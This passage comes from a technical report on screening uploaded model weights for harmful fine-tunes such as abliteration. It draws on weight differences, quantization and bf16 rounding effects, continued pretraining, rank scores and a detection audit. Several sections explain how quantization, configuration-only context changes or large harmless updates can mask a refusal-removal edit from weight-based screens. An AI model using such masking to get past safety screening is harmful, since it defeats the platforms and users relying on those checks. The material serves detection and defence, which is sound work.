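The two quantizers' projections differ by less than half a percentage point, but the hidden preference was more than four times as strong under one as under the other. To find out why, the researchers added HQQ's errors to the 16-bit weights in different arrangements. Four random shuffles of the errors within each group of 64, which kept every magnitude the same, gave preferences between 0.22 and 1.58 times the original strength. Gaussian noise with the same norm in each layer lowered the students' panda probability in all three draws, by 1 to 22 percentage points. The norm of a rounding error is therefore not enough to predict even the direction of its effect on this preference.

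Quantizing only the output layer to 3 bits reduced the students' panda probability to 41 and 42 percent and left the base model's almost unchanged. Fine-tuning had not changed that layer, so if a platform quantizes its base model in the same way, the quantization errors there cancel exactly and ΔW is zero. The weight difference then does not show this change in behaviour.

A score that finds the fine-tune in ΔW can support the claim that someone trained the model in that direction. To learn how strongly a particular quantized file will show the trained behaviour, a platform has to run that file, because neither the score nor a behavioural test of the 16-bit model is enough to determine this. Comparing activations isn't enough either. In a middle layer, the direction that fine-tuning had added kept roughly 90 percent of its orientation under both HQQ and matched noise, although HQQ strengthened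 the preference and the noise weakened it.

It is uncertain how far this extends to harmful fine-tunes. The openly trained students kept 0.98 to 1.04 times their preference at 4 bits when the output layer stayed in 16 bits, and most harmful fine-tuning is more like their training than like training on number sequences. But they trained for only 9 steps, compared with 342 for the panda students, so the study can't separate the effect of the kind of training from that of the size of the update. It also covers only one model and one harmless preference.

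### Counting unchanged weights in bf16

Rounding to 16 bits adds far less noise than 4-bit quantization, but it can erase small updates. Zhu and colleagues use the relative test described earlier, with its 0.1 percent limit, to count the weights that a whole training run leaves unchanged. A fixed tolerance of 0.00001 would count some changed weights as unchanged, because it is larger than the gap between neighboring bf16 values for every weight below about 0.002 in magnitude. In a matrix of normally distributed weights with a typical size of 0.02, about 8 percent are that small.

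Reinforcement learning leaves far more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning, so the number of unchanged weights depends heavily on which base the model is compared with. In one chain of released models, supervised training of Qwen3-8B-Base into Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT left 0.6 percent of weights unchanged, and reinforcement learning from there left 69.5 percent unchanged. A platform that subtracts the original base from the final model will get almost no zeros, because the supervised stage has already changed nearly every weight.

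The position of the zeros can also help distinguish reinforcement learning from DARE. After reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues found the changed weights in bands, along rows of the query, key and value matrices and along columns of attention's output matrix, whereas DARE scatters them evenly. Five runs from the same base model, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. A platform that estimates a DARE drop rate from the share of zeros should first check for these bands. Otherwise, it will wrongly adjust the size of an update from which nothing was dropped.

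### Updates that training never stored

An update too small to change a bf16 weight may still appear in the file later if the training program keeps a 32-bit master copy, so studies of single steps measure something different from studies of whole runs.

Three groups have measured single steps of reinforcement learning that keeps a master copy of the weights. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 percent of gradients were nonzero, so the unchanged weights also receive updates. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AuroraRL*, compared consecutive checkpoints of models with up to 72 billion weights. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, measured a model with 1.7 billion weights.

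Training without a master copy is common in robotics. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, examined 12 open codebases for training models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Nine had a default or documented recipe that keeps trainable weights only in bf16. Singh also fine-tuned one such model, SmolVLA, checking every hundredth step, and sampled published fine-tunes. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, trained a small Qwen language model with and without a master copy, on example answers and on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO). Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found the problem by accident in a first round of experiments, then repeated them with 32-bit weights.

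| Training | Master copy | Interval | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, Miahi and Belilovsky | Yes | One step | About 99% |
| Reinforcement learning, Ruan and colleagues | Yes | One step | 97–99% |
| Reinforcement learning, Gao and Gao | Yes | One step | 99.5–99.6% |
| SmolVLA, learning rate 0.0001, Singh | No | One step | 79–99% |
| SmolVLA, learning rate 0.00001, Singh | No | One step | 96–99.95% |
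| 40 published SmolVLA fine-tunes, Singh | No | Whole run | 22% (median) |
| Small Qwen model, three learning rates, Shiromani | No | Whole run | 36–99% |
| First experiments, Altaf | No | Whole run | 77–98% |
| Repeated experiments, stored in 32 bits, Altaf | Not needed | Whole run | At most 0.001% |

For SmolVLA at the default learning rate, at least 79 percent of updates vanished at each step that Singh checked. But after complete runs at that rate, only about a fifth of the weights in the published models still had their old values, because different weights move at different steps. The share of updates that vanish at a single step is therefore a poor guide to how many zeros a platform will find in ΔW.

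Shiromani's results follow the half-step rule closely. AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so a weight larger than 256 to 512 times the learning rate should never change its bf16 value. In the small Qwen model, 99 percent of weights were above that threshold at a rate of 0.0000005, about 90 percent at 0.000005 and 36 to 46 percent at 0.00005. Singh's measurements fit less well with the simplest version of the rule, which assumes that every step is as large as the learning rate. Steps of that size would have been lost on only 12 percent of SmolVLA's weights at the default rate, and Singh had predicted little or no effect on the robot's success. The half-step rule still holds, but most steps are much smaller than the learning rate. Gao and Gao instead used the measured distribution of step sizes to predict that 0.3 to 0.7 percent of weights would change per step, and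 found that 0.4 to 0.5 percent did.

A size score depends on whether training used a master copy, which a screener may not be able to see. At Shiromani's two lower learning rates, the same training moved the model 1.5 to 14 times as far with a master copy as without one. A threshold set on reference models trained with master copies may therefore miss a harmful full fine-tune trained entirely in bf16. LoRA adapters are less prone to losing updates to rounding because their entries are small and their learning rates are high. For five codebases that train adapters in bf16, Singh estimated that practically no update as large as the learning rate would be lost, though smaller ones might be.

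This loss weakens the training, unlike a merge with DARE. At the default learning rate, SmolVLA completed 69.5 percent of its tasks with a master copy and 59.3 percent with the codebase's usual storage. At a tenth of that rate, it completed 49.3 and 4.3 percent. Replanning more often reduced the gap at the default rate to 4.2 points.

### Zeros that come from saving the file

Developers of language models often keep a higher-precision master copy of the weights during training and round only when they save. Shiromani repeated the DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B twice this way, using the published starting point and recipe. After rounding to bf16, 47.8 and 47.9 percent of the weights were identical to the starting point, compared with 47.9 percent in the released model. Rounding on saving is therefore enough to explain the zero differences in the released model. In three other released DPO stages,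 67 to 79 percent of the weights were identical to the starting point.

Rounding erased almost half the entries of ΔW, but the released update's norm was still within 1 percent of the unrounded repeats because the changes that rounding enlarged made up for those it deleted. A ΔW with 48 percent zeros can therefore have a reliable norm, while one with 90 percent zeros from training without a master copy has a norm several times smaller than the same recipe produces at full precision. The share of zeros alone doesn't show whether the zeros came from rounding after training or from training without a master copy, or whether the model was trained with reinforcement learning.

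Altaf counted only 39 percent zeros in the same OLMo stage. That count leaves out the embedding and output tables, where many rows belong to rare tokens, which probably explains the gap. Altaf also simulated the rounding noise and compared its largest singular value with those of ΔW. In most of the 12 released pairs tested this way, at least 91 percent of the update's directions exceeded this floor, but only 13 percent did in the OLMo DPO stage and 3 percent in the reinforcement learning that followed. (The simulation overstates the noise, because it treats the two files' rounding errors as independent even where a weight hasn't moved.)

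This long tail of weak directions has little effect on E1. Altaf reports stable rank, which is 1/E1. The value for the DPO stage corresponds to an E1 of roughly 0.04, compared with 0.0015 for random matrices of the same shapes. Rounding had not hidden the strong directions, which fits the prediction that 16-bit storage barely changes E1. Counting all nonzero directions would give a very different impression, since rounding may account for much of that count.

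### Exports that undo or change a fine-tune

fp16 has finer steps than bf16, so an fp16 file should be the more faithful copy of a 32-bit master. Gao and Gao found cases where it was the worse one. In their reinforcement learning runs, the master received the updates, but a bf16 copy generated the answers that earned the rewards. The small remainders in the master never took part in that test. On a set of programming problems, one master scored 58.5 percent when they exported it to bf16 and 16.5 percent when they exported it to fp16. The two files differ by no more than about half a bf16 step at any weight. Of nine runs whose masters they evaluated, five had a gap of at least 12 points between master and bf16 copy at some checkpoint, and two still had one at the end.

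This is a reason to screen an upload in its original format. A platform that converts every fp16 upload to bf16 before subtracting, to keep its pipeline uniform, may screen a model that behaves quite differently from the file people download.

Ternary models are even more sensitive to rounding. They store each weight as a code of −1, 0 or +1 with a shared scale. Training adjusts finer hidden values, and a code changes when its hidden value crosses a threshold. Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026), in *Lost in the bf16 Cast*, fine-tuned such models on school mathematics and exported them with the developers' tools, which first round the hidden values to bf16. At a learning rate of about 0.000003, this rounding reversed 96.3 percent of the new nonzero codes in Falcon-E-1B and 95.3 percent of the changed codes in BitCPM-CANN-0.5B. At much higher rates, it reversed 0.6 and 4.0 percent, respectively.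 Falcon-E's accuracy at the low rate fell from 58.8 to 0.8 percent when answers had to follow the trained format, but only to 47.1 percent when any final number counted, so much of the drop came from answers that no longer followed the format.

The BitCPM model also shows that a screener who makes a ternary base with the wrong arithmetic can create a false difference larger than the one left by a real fine-tune. Its developers published both the bf16 values and the ternary version. Without any training, converting the bf16 values with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic gives 6.0 million codes that differ from the published ternary version, while the developers' own arithmetic gives no differences. The low-rate fine-tune changed 1.1 million codes, and after the official export the fine-tuned model differed from the published one in only 99,080, about one-sixtieth as many as the wrong arithmetic produced.

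### Detectors and everyday quantized files

No published study appears to have run a weight-difference detector for harmful fine-tuning on natively quantized GGUF, GPTQ or AWQ files. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* tested backdoors in GGUF files, but the exports it inspected contained only bf16 and 32-bit weights. Researchers have tried ancestry tests on INT8 copies, but identifying a model's ancestry is easier than judging what it learned from fine-tuning.

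The HQQ and NF4 results may not carry over to GPTQ and AWQ. GPTQ corrects for rounding error column by column, so one changed weight can alter the rounding of many others. The errors of an upload and its base would then probably align less well than HQQ's 0.88, leaving more noise after subtraction. AWQ sets its channel scales from sample activations, which fine-tuning can change. A direct test would need no new training if Bao and colleagues' 760 labelled adapters are still available. Someone could merge them into their base models, quantize the results with the usual tools, convert them back to 16 bits, and compare the TRACE scores before and after, once with a full-precision base and once with a base quantized the same way.

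## Measured effects of continued pretraining and longer context

A platform can reproduce rounding error by quantizing its own copy of the base model, but it can't reproduce continued pretraining without the uploader's data and a great deal of computing time. Continued pretraining also changes the weights much more than rounding does. In some released coding and mathematics models, ΔW is about as large as the base weights, and its own strong directions make those of a harmful edit harder to pick out.

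### The size of the update

Dividing the norm of ΔW by the norm of the base weights gives a relative size that can be compared between models. Altaf calculated this ratio for 13 released updates, along with their stable rank, which is 1/E1. The table shows the stable rank divided by the number of directions available in the matrix, so a rank-one edit would score close to 0. Random matrices of the same shapes score 0.34 to 0.43.

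| Update | Relative size | Stable rank, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, preference tuning (DPO) | 0.4% | 0.012 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction release | 1.2% | 0.051 |
| Qwen3-8B, instruction release | 8.4% | 0.082 |
| OLMo 2 1B, supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% | 0.080 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 89% | 0.194 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 92% | 0.191 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 156% | 0.200 |

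The Coder and Math models were trained on far more data than the instruction releases, whose weight differences range from 1.2 to 12.7 percent in relative size. The example abliteration is at the low end of that range, at about 1.6 percent. A size threshold low enough to catch abliteration would therefore flag most instruction releases and every Coder and Math model.

These figures also weaken the earlier test for mismatched weights. Two unrelated matrices of equal norm have a ratio of about 1.41, but Qwen2.5-Math has a ratio of 1.56 even though it descends from its base. Its weights must have grown during training, since two sets of weights with equal norms and a positive cosine would have a ratio below 1.41. The cosine between the two sets of weights is a better test. Altaf found cosines of 0.20 to 0.60 for the three specialists, at least 0.99 for the instruction releases, and 0.00 for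 two OLMo checkpoints that share no starting weights.

*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) used shorter runs, training seven models with 3 to 24 billion weights on about 27 billion tokens of general text, mathematics, code and science. This mid-training, which comes between pretraining and fine-tuning, still changed more than 90 percent of the weights. Later reinforcement learning noticeably changed only about 5 percent of them. The mid-training change was 370 to 580 times as large as this later change. If that is a ratio of norms, reinforcement learning accounts for less than a hundred-thousandth of the squared norm of the total ΔW.

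Reinforcement learning also produced an update of nearly the same size and sparsity when it started from the original base instead of the mid-trained model. The final distances differed by less than 20 percent, but only the mid-trained models became good at contest mathematics. The size and sparsity of the update are therefore poor indicators of what the model can do afterwards.

### Which matrices change

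*Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) breaks down the updates of two medical models, MedGemma-4B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B. Both started from instruction-tuned models, so they represent domain specialization rather than pure continued pretraining. The table covers MedGemma's language layers, and its last column gives the share that random-matrix theory predicts for an unstructured matrix of the same shape.

| Matrix | Relative size of ΔW | Share of squared norm in the 32 strongest directions | Same share in a random matrix |
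|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 37% | 13.7% | about 5% |
| Key | 37% | 14.2% | about 8% |
| Value | 34% | 10.4% | about 8% |
| Attention output | 34% | 12.2% | about 5% |
| Gate | 26% | 3.3% | about 3% |
| Up | 24% | 3.4% | about 3% |
| Down | 37% | 3.9% | about 3% |

By this measure, the MLP updates are barely more concentrated than noise, while the attention updates clearly have some structure. E1 can't exceed the share in the 32 strongest directions, so MedGemma's average E1 over its writers is at most about 0.08, compared with 1 for abliteration alone.

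Averages hide large differences between layers. The down matrix in layer 11 changed by 83 percent and the attention output matrix in layer 19 by 82 percent. Pooling different parts of the model is even more misleading, because MedGemma's image encoder changed much more than its language layers. Including the encoder raises the relative size of the weight difference for query matrices from 37 to 249 percent, which could be mistaken for a sign that the wrong base was subtracted.

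The relative and absolute sizes of a change can also rank matrices differently. Down matrices have the largest relative change in MedGemma's MLP blocks but contribute only 9 percent of the squared norm of the whole language update, because their original weights are small. Attention holds 17 percent of the weights but accounts for 35 percent of the squared change. HuatuoGPT's update is more even, with attention holding 12.6 percent of the weights and accounting for 12.2 percent of the change.

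*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of code and counted the directions needed to capture 90 percent of the squared norm of the weight change, ΔW. After 0.25 billion tokens, the count was already 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter, and it grew with further training. It was higher in MLP matrices than in attention matrices, and higher in the middle layers than in the first and last.

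For one 4,096-by-4,096 query matrix, the count was about 2,000, or half the maximum. Random-matrix theory predicts about 2,090 for pure noise, so by this measure the update looks almost random. The higher counts for MLP matrices may partly reflect their shape, since a random rectangular matrix spreads its squared norm more evenly than a square one. The researchers also noticed the resemblance to noise and concluded that the spectrum of a fully fine-tuned matrix was unremarkable. They analysed only continued pretraining and suggested that instruction-tuning updates might have a lower rank.

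### How the cutoff changes the answer

Altaf tested that suggestion by training two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, in separate runs on four kinds of text: instructions and answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and the same Wikipedia articles with their words shuffled. Each model's runs used the same optimizer settings and nearly the same number of tokens. For comparison, Altaf subtracted one random initialization of the same model from another, which gives a ΔW without any training.

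The simplest measure of rank counts the singular values above a chosen fraction of the largest one. The table gives the results for Qwen.

| ΔW | Directions above 1% of the largest | Directions above 10% of the largest | E1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 97.3% | 78.7% | 0.042 |
| Wikipedia | 97.2% | 77.5% | 0.040 |
| Python code | 97.5% | 79.9% | 0.038 |
| Shuffled words | 94.1% | 53.0% | 0.090 |
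| Random | 99.6% | 96.4% | 0.006 |

At a cutoff of 1 percent, every update looks almost like noise. At 10 percent, nearly all of the noise's directions still pass, but a fifth to a half of the trained updates' directions do not. The difference is larger in SmolLM2, where only 46 percent of the instruction update's directions pass the 10 percent cutoff.

Suppose a matrix has one singular value of 1 and 99 of 0.05. A cutoff of 0.01 counts all 100 directions, and a cutoff of 0.1 counts only one. A fine-tuning update has a milder version of this pattern, with a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. Most of the tail is less than a hundred times weaker than the leading direction, so the lower cutoff counts nearly all of it. In a random matrix, the largest singular value is only about twice the typical one, so few values fall below a tenth of the largest.

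E1 doesn't need a cutoff, but it depends entirely on the strongest direction. E1 for the instruction update is seven times that of noise, while the 1 percent counts for the update and noise are within three percentage points of each other. Both measures describe the same matrix correctly. A platform that uses any of these measures should therefore also calculate it for a random matrix of the same shape.

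### Rank and the purpose of a change

None of these measures singles out instruction tuning. In Qwen, the instruction, Wikipedia and code updates have almost the same E1. In SmolLM2, E1 is 0.083 for the instruction update, which falls between 0.055 for code and 0.096 for Wikipedia. Repeating these runs with new seeds and data samples hardly changed the results.

Altaf also trained Qwen on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then repeated the run with the labels swapped in a random half of the pairs. On new pairs, the first model favoured the preferred answer 65 percent of the time and the second 51 percent, which is chance level. Only the first model had learned a preference, but the two updates had practically the same shape, with E1 values of 0.058 and 0.057.

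Shuffled text gave the most concentrated updates, with an E1 of 0.21 in SmolLM2. Altaf doesn't know why. The result is a reason not to treat concentration as a sign of purpose, because a model can learn little from shuffled text beyond word frequencies.

Rank can still identify a bare abliteration, whose E1 of 1 is far above any value in these runs. Altaf measured no abliterated models, so this conclusion rests on the algebra and Hurtado's measurements. Rank can't distinguish harmful from harmless full fine-tuning, or detect abliteration masked by a much larger update.

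### A longer context window

Developers often extend a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Most do so by changing how the model represents position. For a token at position p, rotary position embedding rotates each pair of query or key entries by this angle:

angle = p · b^(−2i/d),

where i numbers the pairs from zero and d is the number of entries per attention head. The rotary base b is a setting in the configuration file, and it has nothing to do with the base model. In Llama 2, b is 10,000 and d is 128, so the first pair turns by one radian per token and later pairs turn more slowly.

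Vicuna-7B v1.5 16k is a chat model built on Llama 2-7B, which was trained with a window of 4,096 tokens. Vicuna's configuration divides every position by 4, a method called linear scaling, so token 16,384 gets the rotary angles that token 4,096 has in Llama 2. For two tokens eight positions apart, the angles in the first pair of dimensions differ by 2 radians instead of 8, so the tokens' attention score changes even if every weight stays the same.

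If an uploader makes only this change, or only raises the rotary base b, ΔW is zero and the model passes every check based on it. Code Llama uses a base of 1,000,000, which slows the rotation of the last pair about 93-fold and leaves the first pair unchanged. A platform should therefore compare the rotary settings in the two configuration files before it interprets a ΔW of zero.

Vicuna's developers also trained the model on conversations packed into sequences of 16,000 tokens. Its ΔW from Llama 2 therefore includes changes from both learning to chat and adjusting to the compressed positions, and subtraction can't separate them. The rotation acts only on queries and keys, so some of the adjustment probably happens in the matrices that produce them, but training changes the other matrices too.

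Liu and colleagues compressed this combined difference to one sign per weight and one scale per matrix. The compressed model scored 14.5 percent on a set of school mathematics problems, and the original scored 14.2 percent. The signs and scales evidently keep most of what the model learned in training, but the problems are short, so they don't test whether the longer context window still works. Anyone who rebuilds the model also needs the changed configuration.

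A released model may have gone through several such steps. When Runwal and colleagues mid-trained Granite-3.3 on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, it became worse at handling long texts. A brief context-extension phase and a merge largely restored this ability. The finished model's ΔW therefore includes changes from mid-training, context extension and merging, even if its description mentions only better reasoning.

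### Why training hides an edit better than rounding does

After 4-bit quantization, a rank-one edit was still the strongest direction in ΔW, although it accounted for very little of the norm. Whether it would also be the strongest after further training depends on how strong the training's own leading direction is.

Let ρ be the relative size of the harmless update and s its stable rank as a share of the maximum. In a writer with n rows, the update's largest singular value is ρ‖W‖/√(sn), and abliteration along an unremarkable direction has a singular value of about ‖W‖/√n. Dividing the first by the second gives

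strongest harmless direction / edit = ρ/√s.

A large random square matrix has an s of 1/4, so the ratio for rounding noise is 2ρ. Four-bit rounding has a ρ of about 0.1, so the ratio is 0.2 and the edit is five times as strong as the strongest direction in the noise. The supervised stage of OLMo 2 1B has almost the same relative size, but its smaller s raises the ratio to 0.35. At equal norm, structured training therefore produces a stronger top direction than rounding does, though the edit would still rank first here.

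Continued pretraining reverses the order. The strongest harmless direction would be about 2.1 times as strong as the edit for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and 3.5 times as strong for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. These values are rough because s is an average over all types of matrix. An edit is also stronger than this formula assumes if the edited matrix puts an unusually large part of its output along the refusal direction.

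Training also pushes many singular values above the noise edge, whereas after rounding, the edit's singular value may be the only one above it. Altaf counted an average of 66 values above the edge per matrix in Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and 243 in Qwen3-8B. An auditor would have to examine all of them without knowing which one, if any, came from an edit.

MedGemma falls between these cases. Based on the figures in *Beyond Endpoint Gains*, MedGemma's 32 leading directions are typically about 1.05 times as strong as an abliteration edit in the attention output matrices, and about 0.65 times as strong in the down matrices. An edit could therefore still stand out in many down matrices but would be hard to pick out in the attention outputs.

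### A later checkpoint as the base

The most direct remedy is to subtract a checkpoint saved after the large update. *Delta-CoMe* (Ping, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this to compress weight differences rather than to screen checkpoints. For two code models, it subtracted CodeLlama-Python, a version of Llama 2 that Meta had already trained on code, instead of Llama 2. This removes the general code training from ΔW and leaves only the later fine-tuning.

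Measuring ΔW from the checkpoint just before the stage of interest can help a lot, as the three post-training stages of OLMo 2 1B show. The relative size of the weight change is 9.8 percent for supervised fine-tuning and 0.3 percent for reinforcement learning, the last stage. If ΔW is measured from the checkpoint before supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning accounts for about a thousandth of its squared norm. Measuring from the checkpoint just before reinforcement learning leaves only that stage's change, although much of a change that small is rounding.

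The parent checkpoint can be hard to find. The main version of the OLMo 2 1B base model isn't the parent of the released supervised model, and the cosine between the two is 0.00. The closest match was the final checkpoint of the third of three mid-training runs, which the developers had published only as a separate branch. Its cosine with the supervised model is 0.995, compared with 0.991 for the other two runs. For weights of equal norm, the squared distance is proportional to one minus the cosine, so using either of those runs as the parent would nearly double the squared norm of ΔW.

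A rank measure would not have revealed that the base was wrong, because the stable rank was 0.077 of the maximum with the unrelated base and 0.080 with the right one. Checking the cosine first takes very little effort and would have revealed the mistake immediately.

Subtracting an intermediate checkpoint also hides any harm it already contains. If a backdoor entered during the code training, comparing against the code-trained model will not show it. The platform therefore has to trust that checkpoint for some other reason, such as who published it, or screen it separately against the original base.

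### Subtracting a sibling's update

If no intermediate checkpoint is available, a platform might estimate the harmless part of a suspect model's update from another model with similar training. If the two updates have the same norm and the cosine between them is c, subtracting one from the other leaves √(2 − 2c) times the original norm, which is a reduction only if c is above 0.5. Li and colleagues compared two Gemma fine-tunes from the same institute and found a cosine of 0.58, so subtraction would remove 8 percent of the norm. For a typical pair in their data, with a cosine near zero, subtraction would increase the norm by 41 percent.

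Siblings share some of their strongest directions, which matter most when looking for an edit. Altaf compared the 16 leading output directions of pairs of updates, where an overlap of 1 means that they span the same space. Runs on the same kind of data with different seeds overlapped by 0.26 to 0.32 in Qwen and 0.34 to 0.51 in SmolLM2. Runs on different data overlapped by 0.20 to 0.22 in Qwen and 0.12 to 0.13 in SmolLM2, and random directions by at most 0.04. Even a close sibling would therefore account for at most about half of the leading space.

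Subtracting clean fine-tunes helped Khilar find every trigger, but those models shared a short training recipe. Continued pretraining on unknown data is much harder to match.

Subtraction works almost perfectly when the uploader has added a known update to the weights. In one experiment, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) mid-trained a base model and added the resulting weight difference to the public instruction-tuned version, a method it calls grafting. A platform with both the original and the mid-trained base could subtract the same difference and recover the instruction-tuned model, apart from rounding. The grafted model quoted phrases from the mid-training text while reasoning, so the update carried information into it. As with any sibling, subtracting the known update also hides anything harmful in it from the comparison.

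### Scoring fewer matrices

A platform could also leave out the matrices that domain training changes most, but the medical models have no obvious group to drop. In MedGemma, applying only the MLP changes reproduced 70 percent of the gain on medical exam questions, while applying the changes to random selections of matrices with about as many weights reproduced 81 percent on average. HuatuoGPT gave a similar result, with 102 percent for the MLP changes and 112 percent for the random selections, so the update that carries its medical skill isn't confined to one type of matrix.

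Abliteration edits only matrices that write to the residual stream, so it makes sense to restrict the score to them. This removes irrelevant changes from a total norm, but it can't improve E1 within a single matrix, because the harmless update and the edit both change that matrix. MedGemma's figures suggest giving more weight to MLP down-projections than to attention output projections, and more weight to layers that changed little.

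Abliteration removes the same output direction from every writer, which a platform could use to detect it. Placing the ΔW matrices of L writers side by side makes the edit √L times as strong, while harmless directions that differ between layers don't reinforce each other. If the harmless update behaved like noise, an edit in a single square writer would be detectable only for ρ below 1. Placing L such writers side by side would raise this limit to L^(1/4), or about 2.7 for the 56 writers of a 28-layer model. Qwen2.5-Math's ρ of 1.56 is below that limit.

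Real updates may also share output directions across layers. Altaf found that in most layers of the last third of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the leading directions of the instruction and code updates tended to favour frequent tokens. A harmless direction shared in this way would also grow when the matrices are combined. A platform could test the method by abliterating a specialist such as Qwen2.5-Coder and checking whether the direction it removed ranks above those already present in the clean specialist.

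## Screening and lineage tests on released checkpoints

Hurtado tested E1 on public checkpoints from the Qwen, DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and counted both missed cases and false alarms. Unlike checkpoints in a controlled experiment, whose full history the researcher knows, uploads to a hosting site combine different recipes, bases and formats, often with no record of them.

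### The checkpoints in the abliteration audit

The registry for this audit lists 273 checkpoints. Hurtado fully processed only 71 of them, because each one required downloading the full weights, generating answers to harmful prompts and calculating the scores on a single workstation. Qwen3Guard, a language model that classifies other models' answers, classified answers from 57 of the 71 as unsafe, and these 57 checkpoints became the positive examples. Hurtado left out the other 14, which still refused harmful requests.

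The negative examples are 37 public edits with no safety purpose: 26 instruction fine-tunes, nine merges and two models in a separate instruction-tune category. None of them is a quantized file, so the audit can't measure how often harmless GGUF, GPTQ or AWQ copies would cause false alarms.

Hurtado calls all 57 positives abliterations, but according to the appendix, the positives can also include models fine-tuned to be uncensored. The detection rates combine both kinds. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't necessarily produce a rank-one ΔW, so these rates could understate how well E1 detects abliteration alone.

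Leaving out the 14 refusing models also makes the task easier than the one a platform faces. If some of them are failed abliterations, they behave safely even though their weights contain a narrow edit. The combined score described below flagged five of the 37 harmless checkpoints. If it also flagged all 14 refusing models, and the platform counted them as harmless, the false-positive rate would rise from 14 percent (5 of 37) to 37 percent (19 of 51).

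The labels seem fairly reliable as a measure of refusal. Hurtado ran saved answers from 59 checkpoints through a second guard model, from another company, which judged whether each answer was harmful. The two guards agreed on 55 checkpoints. In three of the four disagreements, the checkpoint had complied with the request without producing anything the second guard judged harmful.

### Activations and weights combined

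The audit's best results come from adding E1 to a second score, for which the platform has to run the model. Hurtado wrote a harmless counterpart for each of 500 harmful prompts, with the same leading verb and a similar topic. In each of the middle layers, the base model's average activations on the two sets give a refusal direction. The gap is the distance between the two averages along that direction, averaged over the layers. The score divides the checkpoint's gap by the base's:

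gap ratio = gap(checkpoint) / gap(base).

If the gap is 10 in the base and 2 in the checkpoint, the gap ratio is 0.2. This suggests that the checkpoint no longer separates harmful requests from harmless ones the way the base does. An intact model should have a ratio near 1.

A low gap ratio and a high E1 both point to abliteration. To combine them, Hurtado standardizes each score using its mean and standard deviation over a reference population, then subtracts the standardized gap ratio from the standardized E1. The population therefore determines how much weight each score gets. Leaving out one checkpoint at a time hardly changed the AUROC, but this doesn't test a population with a very different mixture of models.

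For the held-out results in the table, Hurtado set the threshold on three families and applied it to the fourth, then repeated this for each family. Hurtado chose the threshold that maximized the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent intervals.

| Score | AUROC on all 94 checkpoints | Detected in held-out families | False positives in held-out families |
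|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 0.95 (0.90–0.98) | 90% (81–96%) | 11% (3–22%) |
| Gap ratio alone | 0.84 (0.75–0.92) | 83% (72–91%) | 27% (14–43%) |
| E1 alone | 0.90 (0.84–0.96) | 72% (60–82%) | 11% (3–22%) |

The last row shows the results a platform can expect if it looks only at weights. E1 had the same false-positive rate as the combined score, but it missed about 16 of the 57 uncensored models instead of about six. A fixed threshold of 0.5 on E1 would have detected 90 percent of the uncensored models, but it would also have flagged eight of the 37 harmless checkpoints (22 percent).

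The intervals are probably too narrow for a new model family. Hurtado calculated them by resampling individual decisions, which treats checkpoints from the same family as independent. The data cover only four families, so they reveal little about how much results vary between families.

E1 added most where refusal didn't follow the single direction that the gap ratio measures. The tool Heretic can remove several refusal directions at once, and some reasoning models decide whether to refuse while writing out their reasoning, after the point where the gap ratio is measured. Abliteration still produces a low-rank ΔW in these cases, so E1 remains high. When Hurtado set its threshold on all 94 checkpoints, the combined score missed four uncensored models, all of them ordinary abliterations.

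### Harmless checkpoints that the audit flagged

The breakdown of errors by type also uses the threshold set on all 94 checkpoints. It covers the combined score, not E1 alone.

| Type of harmless checkpoint | Number | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction fine-tune | 26 | 3 (12%) |
| Merge | 9 | 2 (22%) |
| Instruction-tune | 2 | 0 |
| All | 37 | 5 (14%) |

Merges had a higher false-positive rate than fine-tunes, but fine-tunes produced more of the false positives, so Hurtado's conclusion that false positives concentrate in merges is true only of the rate. The higher rate could be due to chance. If five false positives fell at random on these 35 fine-tunes and merges, at least two would fall on merges 38 percent of the time. Two false positives in nine merges are also compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3 to 60 percent. The result fits the prediction that averaging models with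 a shared direction can raise E1, but the sample is far too small to confirm it, and Hurtado doesn't separate the merges by formula.

More surprisingly, eight of the 37 harmless checkpoints had an E1 of at least 0.5. The highest average in Altaf's controlled full fine-tunes was 0.21, from training on shuffled words. The two studies average over different matrices, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Some of the released fine-tunes may contain a LoRA adapter with one dominant direction. Others may descend from an abliterated model, or be merges that include one, without the model card making this clear. A platform that based its threshold only on Altaf's runs would have expected almost no false alarms.

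The negatives also include no models with extra safety training, which Hurtado points out makes the false-positive rate optimistic. The evidence is the abliterated model mentioned earlier, which Hurtado trained to refuse again. Its refusal rate rose to 100 percent, compared with 12 percent for a copy without this training, while E1 stayed at 1.0. However, the model's ΔW from the original probably still contained the abliteration edit, which could account for the high score. Testing how safety training alone affects E1 would require applying it to a model that had never been abliterated.

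In another test, Hurtado removed a direction perpendicular to the refusal direction. The model still refused every harmful request and its gap ratio was 0.99, but E1 was again 1.0. This shows much more clearly that E1 responds to the shape of an edit, regardless of the edit's effect on the model. When Hurtado removed the refusal direction itself, the model gave unsafe answers to 75 percent of harmful prompts and the gap ratio fell to about zero.

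### How strong a real abliteration edit is

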